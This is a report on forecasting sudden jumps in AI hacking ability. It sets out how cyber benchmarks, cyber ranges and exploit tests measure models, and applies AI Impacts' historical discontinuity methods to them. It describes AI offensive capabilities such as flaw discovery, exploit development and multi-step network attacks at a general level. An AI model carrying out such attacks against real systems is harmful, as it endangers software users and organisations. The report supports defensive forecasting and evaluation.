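# Forecasting sudden jumps in AI hacking ability from the history of technology

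## What is being forecast, and how AI hacking ability is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do part of a hacker's work. They read code, look for weaknesses and write programs to exploit them. Governments, companies and academics measure this ability with sets of tasks, which testers run again when a developer finishes a new model. Scores usually rise over time, and a forecaster can fit a curve to them and extend it a few months to guess how the next model will do.

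The guess will be badly wrong if the next model scores far above the curve. How likely is that on a given test of hacking skill? Does the history of technologies that improved very suddenly help us estimate the probability?

"Far above" is usually measured in time. A model is two years early if it reaches a score two years before the past trend predicted, and progress that comes much earlier than predicted is a discontinuity. Forecasting one therefore requires naming a test, holding the test conditions fixed and specifying which earlier models set the trend. The forecast applies only to that test, since a model can improve greatly on one set of tasks and barely at all on another. It is also weak evidence of how many attacks will occur in the world. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches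 at record rates for months, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

The main historical record is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies last substantially updated in 2020. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI whose founders, according to Discover magazine, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve abruptly on the way to human-level ability, which people in the field disagreed about. They planned to count how often other technologies had jumped, use that frequency as a starting estimate, and then adjust it with evidence specific to AI. They also looked for circumstances that tend to come before a jump. They did not have hacking in mind, so applying their numbers to a cyber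 benchmark needs a separate justification.

### Why the timing matters

Defenders need time to deal with a software flaw, because its maintainers have to write a fix and every organisation that runs the software then has to install it. There are already many flaws to fix. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that big technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AI speeds up finding flaws and writing fixes, but the organisations that use the software still have to install them. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

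*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examines one strong model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It concludes that if such abilities became widely available, users would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. How soon that happens depends partly on how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up with the leading ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's science and technology department, found in its internal evaluations of 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. AISI later found narrower gaps but cautioned that these may not hold for the newest models. Defenders can use this delay to prepare, and they get more time if they can forecast the leading models' abilities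 from the trend, but a sudden jump would leave them with only the delay.

AI companies have schedules too, because several tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, grades a model's hacking ability as High or, above that, Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected and important real systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

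The same statement, dated 7 August 2026, shows a company introducing security measures at short notice that it could have prepared in advance with a year's warning. Tests over "the past few days" on a forthcoming model, Astra, had led OpenAI to conclude the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). When OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, it gave it the Critical rating, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring among the accompanying restrictions.

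### Finding a flaw and using it

Epoch AI distinguishes two abilities that an attacker needs to break into a program. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, for example by reading through a large body of code to find a line that could let someone corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. In the same example, the attacker would need to find an input that corrupts the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run code of the attacker's choosing. A weakness that the software's maintainers don't yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

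The distinction matters for forecasting because finding flaws and exploiting them need not improve together, and finding them is much harder to measure. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single scale, the Cyber-ECI. Most of them measure exploit development, often by giving the model a description of the flaw. For discovery in source code, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark in June 2026 that could still distinguish between the strongest models. It looked instead at how many vulnerabilities companies had reported over time, but that count rises when companies spend more on searching, even if the models haven't improved. A trend on the Cyber-ECI is therefore mostly a trend in exploiting flaws, and forecasters who use it should make that clear.

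The skills of finding flaws and exploiting them overlap somewhat. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that writes good exploits will also raise fewer false alarms when it looks for flaws.

### Four kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks come from competitions between human hackers. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, inside a deliberately weak system, and anyone who retrieves the string has solved the task, which makes marking trivial. One task in AISI's collection involves reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. A human expert might need about 12 hours for this task, according to Digital Today. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Another widely used set, Cybench, takes 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. The format's weakness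 is that each task is self-contained. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that even the expert tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

Exploit benchmarks use real flaws from the past, and Epoch AI describes three of them. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model reads a description of a flaw and tries to build an exploit with the usual protections switched on. Its score depends on how far it gets through a series of 16 capabilities, with full marks for running arbitrary code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws from several kinds of software, switches the standard protections off, and gives no partial credit. CyberGym has 1,507 flaws and requires only a crash, which must disappear when the tester runs the corrected version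 of the program. These tests differ enough that a headline about an "exploit benchmark" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Testers can report the average number of steps a model completes or end-to-end success, which counts an attempt only if the model finishes every step. A second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", centres on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Both ranges are easier targets than a well-run company because no defenders respond and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

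AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is meant to answer part of that complaint. The builders of earlier ranges planted a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy has no planted path. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route through an enterprise network whose security design had passed a review. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the NCSC did the review. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

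Some tests ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software instead of a simulation. The clearest example is FrontierCyber, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model gets a current, off-the-shelf piece of software or hardware and a goal that the testers can check, with no planted weakness and no known route to the goal. One challenge was to make an app on an up-to-date phone change a text message when it had permission only to read them. Some challenges need a new vulnerability, and others can be solved with a known one in a realistic configuration. These tests are the closest to what worries people, but they are hard to score. A model may fail because it is weak or because the target is secure. The four difficulty grades (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) are Irregular's predictions, since nobody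 has a worked solution to grade from. Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, which resembles a cyber range and counts only complete attacks, and a set of short single-skill tasks called Atomic Challenges.

### How testers turn attempts into a trend

A percentage of tasks solved is hard to extrapolate because it cannot go above 100. A time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives every task in its suite of self-contained exercises a human completion time, based on timing experts for over a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on all the tasks and uses the pattern of successes to estimate how long a task can get before the success rate falls to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model,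 this time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI would therefore expect it to succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The 16 minutes refers to the expert's working time, not the model's, and the model still fails at some tasks that humans finish quickly.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of whichever models led the field at each date. The curve has one number of real interest, the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. If the horizon starts at H₀ and the doubling time is d months, then after t months the curve stands at

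H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

With a hypothetical doubling time of six months, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to 64 minutes after one year and to a little over four hours after two. AISI calls the exponential an imperfect model and does not treat it as a prediction.

Every such figure also depends on the token budget, the cap on how much text a model may process in one attempt, measured in tokens (fragments of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons and up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. It keeps the time-horizon budget low to compare old and new models on equal terms, and accepts that this understates what the newer ones can do. The number of attempts allowed can also change a score a good deal, even on the same tasks. Many benchmarks report the success rate of a single attempt, but OpenAI credits a model on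 capture-the-flag tasks if any one of 12 attempts works, and it allows 16 on its internal cyber ranges.

Finally, tests can become saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The highest achievable score is often below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaws had descriptions too vague to work from, so it treats 95% as a perfect score. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required attack, and Epoch AI sets the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 of the 898. Time horizons have a ceiling too. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, which leaves very few tasks for measuring a stronger model. Saturation is a serious problem for detecting jumps, because a saturated test can show that a model beat the trend but not by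 how much.

### The models, in order

Five models from 2026 matter most for the question. Anthropic made the earliest and OpenAI made the other four.

| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April (announcement) |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | by 30 April (AISI's report on it) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | by 7 August (OpenAI had rated it High) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September (launch) |
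| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November (release) |

The September date comes from Mathrubhumi (2026) and the November one from Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*. Such dates are slightly imprecise, which matters when measuring how many months early a model arrived. Constantin notes that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the public got it. Mythos Preview is even harder to date because testers had two versions: an early checkpoint (a saved state from partway through development) and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April so they could secure their software. Epoch AI attributes part of the public argument about the model to people comparing different versions under one name.

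## What counts as a discontinuity and how its size is measured

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many more years the same progress would have taken on the old trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how its researchers turned a loose suggestion, such as that the cotton gin was a breakthrough, into a number of years. They chose a metric, worked out how fast it had been improving, compared the new record with where that pace would have led, and judged whether the gap was a clear break with the past. Each step requires judgment, and for one ship the choice of curve alone changes the answer from about 11 years to more than 400.

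### From a breakthrough to a number of years

Whether a new technology counts as a discontinuity can depend on the metric. A new cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, could be judged by the pounds of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of workers injured by gins. The same gin might cause a large jump in one of these and barely change another. The researchers mostly chose metrics that people cared about and for which they could find data. They excluded metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as deliveries of fizzy water to one researcher's street in the weeks when her household discovered a cheap shop.

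Next, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress. For each new record, a researcher judged whether the earlier ones followed a straight line (the same amount of progress each year) or an exponential curve (the same percentage each year). They usually treated the points as a line if they did not bend upwards, and leaned towards an exponential in ambiguous cases. They did not normally search for a curve that fitted better. They then calculated the rate as the average progress between the first and last points of the stretch they had chosen.

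A record can count as a discontinuity only if there are at least two earlier points, because one point gives no pace to compare it with. When progress seems to have sped up, the researchers generally wait for two fast points in a row before concluding that the pace has changed, and they measure the third against a new, faster trend. A single surprising record therefore changes the expected pace only slightly.

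With a straight-line trend, the size of the discontinuity is

size = (new − old) / r − t,

where r is the past rate per year and t is the number of years since the last record. AI Impacts gives an invented example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old pace. Five years have gone by, so the development is 95 years early.

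The George Washington Bridge is a real example of the same calculation. According to Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, the record span for suspension bridges grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over a century at that pace.

On an exponential trend the constant is the doubling time, d. Getting from the old value to the new one takes log₂(new/old) doublings (two for a fourfold gain, three for an eightfold one), so the formula becomes

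size = d × log₂(new/old) − t.

Because t is subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress in a day has a discontinuity of zero. Likewise, an AI developer that releases nothing for a year and then publishes a model with a year's worth of improvement has not beaten the trend.

Both formulas measure from the last actual record, even if that record was a little above or below the long-run trend. There is some evidence that this is a good way to forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used cost data for 53 technologies to make forecasts from many past dates. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so the best forecast starts from the current cost. On average, this predicted costs better than fitting a line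 through all the past points, especially over short periods.

Finally, the researcher decides whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that the earlier data show a trend clear enough that the new record falls outside any plausible continuation of it. If the earlier points are few or scattered, the record still counts as a discontinuity, but not a robust one. AI Impacts has no statistical test for this, and the researcher judges by eye.

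Farmer and Lafond give a formula for how much a short history increases forecast error. If a forecaster looks one year ahead and knows only the last five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 times the variance of the technology's yearly changes, as estimated from those five (own arithmetic from their formula). With twenty yearly changes, it is 1.2 times. A benchmark on which five or six models have set records is closer to the first case, so a score that looks far off the trend line may not be a clear departure from the trend.

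### One ship, three trends

The *Great Eastern* was an enormous passenger steamship launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest battleships, because the researchers had no long record of the largest ships of every kind. This substitution is reasonable because RMS *Persia*, the largest ship in the world in 1855, was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships, so the record for all ships cannot have been rising much faster than the navy's.

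The main measure is an old estimate of cargo capacity in tons, calculated from a ship's length and width. The naval record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, a doubling time of about 163 years. Three years later, the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, 6.0 times the 1855 record. That is 2.58 doublings, which would take about 419 years at the earlier rate. Subtracting the three years that had passed gives 416 years, which matches the figure AI Impacts reports. Using displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, AI Impacts gets 407 years.

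A straight line through the same two naval records rises by less than 11 tons a year. By that line, the ship would have been nearly 1,800 years early (own arithmetic).

The third trend is a hyperbola, a curve that steepens so quickly that it reaches infinity on a definite date. AI Impacts noticed that 1 divided by the cube of the naval tonnage falls towards zero in a roughly straight line and would reach it in about 1869. On this curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by displacement. The tonnage curve reaches every ship size by 1869, so even an infinitely large ship launched in 1858 would have been just 11 years ahead of the trend.

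The hyperbola fits the warships better than the usual lines and exponentials do. Naval tonnage has no discontinuities of more than ten years when measured against the hyperbola, compared with eleven against the usual trends. But the hyperbola also implies infinitely large ships, which makes it useless as a forecast beyond the 1860s. Someone who trusted it in 1858 would have expected the *Great Eastern* to lose its record within a few years, but nobody built a longer ship until 1899 or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901. The long wait suggests that the ship really was exceptional, although 416 years is a very precise estimate of the discontinuity.

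AI forecasters can run into the same problem. If a doubling time keeps getting shorter, they may be tempted to fit an accelerating curve, which can make almost any later jump look small. That may be justified because the curve has described the past well, but the curve could also be about to fail, as the ship curve did.

The right trend also sometimes becomes clear only later. Korzekwa gives the example of the speed of steamships across the Atlantic, which could have been growing either linearly or exponentially when aeroplanes arrived. Later voyages showed that the growth was linear, and relative to that trend the first non-stop flight was hundreds of years early. A forecaster at the time might well have assumed exponential growth, and would have been wrong by far fewer years. Korzekwa therefore separates what happened from what someone could have predicted. AI Impacts concentrated on the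 first, partly because it does not require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought, but anyone forecasting the next AI model has to deal with the second.

### Jumps, changes of pace and surprises

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From their discovery in 1911 until 1986, the record for this temperature rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic, yttrium barium copper oxide, raised the record to 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old pace but took only one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts it as a 140-year discontinuity.

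After the jump, the record rose by what AI Impacts estimates was 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old pace. The ceramic therefore brought both a jump and a change in growth rate, while the *Great Eastern* brought only a jump, at least on the measures where its record stood for four decades. Forecasters can reasonably expect more fast progress after a change in growth rate, but after a one-off jump the next record may take a long time. Nobody can tell on the day of the jump which has happened, which is a good reason for AI Impacts' rule of waiting for a third fast point.

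Growth can also change pace without a large jump. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year in the period before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 miles per hour a year afterwards. Yet AI Impacts found no record more than ten years ahead of average progress since the beginning, because the fast records followed one another closely. When it instead split the history into several straight-line trends, it found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years.

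The printing press is a similar case. The number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43. The data also contain a discontinuity around the same time, but Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that it was not much larger than others in nearby centuries and regards the faster growth as the clearer effect.

Fast growth does not count as a discontinuity if it was already fast. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar modules per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, but most of that drop accumulated over decades of fairly steady decline. In computer chess, which is closer to AI hacking, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018. Grace describes the trend as so smooth that a point four years ahead of it, in 2008, stands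 out. A hacking score that kept doubling every 4.7 months would grow almost sixfold in a year (own arithmetic) without any discontinuity.

The size of a discontinuity is different from how much it surprised people. In 1986, a year before the 93-kelvin ceramic, physicists found a related material that superconducted at 35 kelvin. The accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, and the discovery won a Nobel Prize. But it was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace considers it surprising mainly because of the theory.

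The second telegraph cable across the Atlantic was the reverse case. It sent short messages at a speed that the previous trend, which included the first cable, would have taken another 1,335 years to reach. But the first cable had worked very badly, and the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. Korzekwa argues that people at the time would have forecast better by asking when somebody would fund another attempt, or get a normal cable working, than by extending the trend. Experts' surprise at an AI model is therefore weak evidence about the size of a jump, and experts may have expected a jump that looks big on a graph.

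### Carrying the measure over to AI

The exponential formula works just as well in months. Suppose a new model multiplies the time horizon on a set of hacking tasks by four, three months after the previous record. AISI has estimated the doubling time of its cyber time horizon at 8 months and, later, at 4.7 months. With the longer figure the new model is

8 × log₂(4) − 3 = 13 months early.

With the shorter one it is

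4.7 × log₂(4) − 3 = 6.4 months early.

The model and its score are the same in both cases. The model would need a nearly elevenfold gain to be 13 months ahead of the faster trend. These calculations, like the others in this part, are this report's own and use AI Impacts' measure.

AI time horizons double so quickly that the historical size classes are almost useless for AI. A moderate discontinuity starts at ten years of progress. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is about 25.5 doublings, so a model would have to beat the last record by a factor of roughly 50 million, even if it appeared right after that record. An older model's horizon of 16 minutes would have to grow to about 13 million hours, or more than 6,000 years of full-time work by one expert. AISI's suite stops at 12 hours. At a doubling time of 8 months, the required gain is still about 33,000-fold. A large discontinuity starts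 at a hundred years of progress, which even on the slower trend would require a gain by a factor with more than 45 digits.

Failing to find a moderate discontinuity on a cyber test is very weak evidence about whether AI hacking ability jumps, because the test could not have detected a discontinuity of that size.

One way around the problem is to measure how many times better the new record was than the last one, regardless of the pace of the old trend. The table does this for five historical jumps. The years are from AI Impacts, and the other figures are this report's own calculations. The last column shows how long the same multiple would take at a doubling time of 4.7 months, before subtracting the time since the previous record.

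| Event | Metric | Years early | Multiple of previous record | Time needed at a 4.7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Displacement | 407 | about 5 | 11 months |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 | over 2,000 | over 50 months |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | about 4 | 9 months |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | about 500 | about 35 | 24 months |
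| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 2.7 | 7 months |

Jumps of several centuries shrink to around a year or two, except for nuclear weapons. In these terms, a fourfold gain in AI hacking ability would be as large a jump as the first flight across the Atlantic.

The multiple for the missile is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the average speed of the first missiles at 5,000 knots or more, and probably nearer 10,000. At 5,000 knots, the multiple would be 17 instead of 35. The classification in years is more reliable, because the missile counts as a large discontinuity at any speed above 2,314 knots.

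### Which scale is fair?

One clear advantage of multiples is that they don't make trivial gains look historic. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure in existence at 153 metres, two metres taller than the previous record holder. Because that record had hardly moved for millennia, AI Impacts' method counts the cathedral as 138 years early, almost the same as the superconductor that nearly tripled the old temperature record. This can happen with any very slow trend, and many trends from before 1800 were very slow.

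The size of a jump, expressed as a multiple of the previous record, depends on the units. *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study of the *Great Eastern*, gives the ship's length as 211 metres, not quite twice that of its predecessors. By tonnage it was six times the naval record. These figures are consistent, since doubling every dimension of a ship makes its volume eight times larger. Measuring the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate avoids this problem as long as growth is exponential and the ships keep their proportions. Volume grows by a larger factor than length but also doubles faster, so the ship is the same number of years ahead of the trend on both measures.

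A multiple of the last record also includes the improvement that the trend already predicted. Comparing the new score with the predicted score instead corrects for this. The correction is small for old warships, whose record would have risen by about 1% in three years, but large for AI. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the trend predicts a gain of 1.56 times over three months, so a model that scores four times the record set three months earlier is only 2.6 times as good as predicted. With a doubling time of 8 months, it is 3.1 times as good. In general, a model that arrives one doubling time early is twice as good as the trend predicted, and one that arrives two doubling times early is four times as good.

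To judge whether the gap is unusual, we need to know how much the trend normally varies, as well as the corrected multiple. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. They measured each technology's average yearly improvement as a change in the logarithm of its cost. The typical random deviation in a year was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times that improvement. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. It may reflect a trade-off between risk and return in investment, or fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

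It is sensible to measure deviations in years of progress, but the threshold for a discontinuity has to account for each trend's usual scatter. Dividing a deviation by the trend's annual rate of improvement converts it into years. On this scale, a normal year's fluctuation equals about three-quarters of a year's progress for a fast-moving technology and nearly two years' progress for one that improves by 2% a year. For one that improves by 0.4% a year, as naval tonnage did, it would be more than five years' progress. A fixed threshold of ten years is therefore easy to cross on a very slow trend and practically impossible to cross on a fast one.

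If AI hacking ability followed Farmer and Lafond's relationship, and the random shocks in different months were independent, the fourfold gain in three months would be about 1.4 standard deviations above a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months, which is unremarkable. It would be about 2.8 standard deviations above a trend with a doubling time of 8 months, which is rare if the shocks follow a normal distribution.

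These figures are rough because Farmer and Lafond studied costs, not test scores, and both AI trends are faster than any in their data. The fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, took about ten months to halve in cost. A forecaster with enough past models should use the scatter in the benchmark's own scores instead. The size of a reported jump means little without the gain in score, the time since the last record and the doubling time before the jump.

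## How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust discontinuity equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. This percentage is not a good estimate of the chance that a cyber benchmark will jump, because many of the trends ran for centuries and the researchers had looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped.

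The base rate of an event is how often it happened in past cases of the same kind. A useful base rate for jumps has to account for how the researchers picked their cases, and it has to be stated per unit, such as per year or per new record. The choice between per year and per new record changes a yearly forecast for AI by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Eighty-eight discontinuities and ten events

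AI Impacts counted discontinuities of ten years or more, and then separated out the large ones and the robust ones.

| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Most of the 88 jumps are not robust, and many occurred in the same trends. Eighteen trends had none, while the tonnage of Royal Navy battleships had eleven.

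The 14 large robust discontinuities came from only ten events, because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, counts three times because AI Impacts kept three records of the tallest structures. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for tonnage and displacement. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic also counts twice, for passenger speed and military payload speed. The other seven events are the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, the 93-kelvin superconductor and the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of 1918 that could fire a shell 25 miles into the air.

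Grace thinks the number of events is more interesting than the number of discontinuities, since a researcher can always define more metrics that resemble the ones already in the collection. But ten events is a small sample for a forecast. If jumps arrive at random, seeing ten is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18 (95% interval, this report's calculation), so chance alone could make the resulting rates wrong by a factor of two. The researchers' judgments add some doubt too. Grace would not be surprised if more checking changed the list by one or two events, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

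### How the cases were found

The investigation began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. AI Impacts says they came from questions on Facebook and Quora, from personal contacts and from a bounty on its website. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns and noted what the graphs were about. By December 2019 they had examined around fifty of the suggestions only partly or not at all. They left many out because they could not find data.

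Cases collected this way will contain too many jumps. Suppose there are 1,000 trends and 50 of them jumped. People notice half of the jumps and suggest those 25 trends, along with 53 others that only sound dramatic. A researcher who studies all 78 will find a jump in 32% of them, although only 5% of the 1,000 trends jumped.

AI Impacts knew this. It wanted to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find and in what situations they arise, so it did not try to draw a representative sample. It describes its cases as probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities and offers the results only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

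The bias may be smaller than the procedure suggests, because people were rather bad at guessing which technologies had jumped. Penicillin did not produce a discontinuity in deaths from syphilis, nor did breech-loading rifles in the firing rate of guns. The researchers also found many discontinuities where they weren't particularly looking. If the suggestions were poor guesses, the collection is closer to a random sample, and the 32% figure needs less correction.

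AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* described jumps of more than about ten years of progress as rare on natural and desirable metrics. Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. By 2020 she thought the search had just been ineffective, and that discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though "still not that common".

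### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem. For *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he had studied the ship *Great Eastern* and the record time for travelling around the world, and found four discontinuities in the travel record. But he had noticed the ship because it was surprising, so he warned that it provided little evidence about base rates and suggested working through a Wikipedia list instead.

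In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere examined 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology. The list's editors were probably not thinking about discontinuities, so they would not have favoured technologies that jumped. Sempere read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called the discontinuity "big" in 12 technologies (24% of the sample), including aviation, radar, transistors and printing.

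This method can cover technologies that lack a good series of numbers, but it depends on one person's impressions, and Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. "Big" is also a looser standard than "large and robust". To adjust for this, he assumed that about a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, which gives 4 out of 50, or 8%. He based that third on AI Impacts' 32%, so the 8% is not an independent check on AI Impacts' work. Sempere also thought that requiring robustness excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

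Sempere then estimated the yearly chance of a technology's first big discontinuity. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. But people dreamed of flight for millennia before anyone could work on it seriously, so he dropped printing and counted from 1750, or from when work on the technology began if that was later. The eleven remaining waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which is roughly 1% a year.

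The 1% applies only to technologies that jump at some point, and a forecaster doesn't know which ones will, so Sempere multiplied it by the chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity, about 10% (the 8%, rounded up). This gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average. The agreement means less than it seems to, because Sempere took one of the inputs from AI Impacts and measured the waits for big discontinuities, not large robust ones. Using his original 24% instead of the 10% would give nearly 0.3% a year (own arithmetic).

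A member of the AI Impacts team compared the two samples in a reply to Sempere's post. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that turned out to have a large robust discontinuity. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would have been strong candidates. Multiplying them is therefore reasonable, but the team member argued that the result might be too high.

Eight technologies on Sempere's list were also in AI Impacts' collection, and he had rated seven of them as plausibly having big discontinuities. AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven. That is more than 32%, which by itself suggests that Sempere's estimate was too low. However, some of his entries are whole fields, such as robotics, while others are as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, and a jump in any of them could make the field look discontinuous.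 The chance of a jump in one particular technology would then be much lower than in its field.

Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to distinguish these percentages. He also sorted his list into 21 broad entries and 29 narrower ones, and found that 24% of each group had big discontinuities. Medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group, at 29% against 10%. This comparison is small and relies on his own sense of what is broad, so it doesn't rule out the objection. A single cyber benchmark is also narrower than anything on the list. The 8% is better suited to forecasting whether AI hacking as a field will ever have a large jump than to forecasting jumps on one benchmark.

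### A rate per year, per record or per unit of progress

AI Impacts states the frequency of large robust discontinuities in three ways:

- The average trend had 0.001 of them a year, or 0.1%.
- On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities.
- On average, 14% of a trend's total progress came from them.

A reasonable starting estimate is 0.1% for the chance that a metric will jump next year, and 1.4% for the chance that a new record, already known to be coming, will be a jump. The 14% is the chance that a jump, instead of ordinary progress, carries the technology past a particular level that matters, such as the ability at which a company has promised to introduce stronger safeguards. It is ten times the chance per data point because a jump advances the metric far more than an ordinary record does.

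The first two rates differ because records used to be rare. Dividing one by the other implies a new data point about every 14 years (own arithmetic, and only a rough guide, since both rates are averages over very different trends). AI developers release new models every few weeks or months. If ten leading models come out in a year and each has a 1.4% chance of being a jump, the chance of at least one is

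1 − (1 − 0.014)^10 ≈ 13%.

The yearly rate gives 0.1% for the same year.

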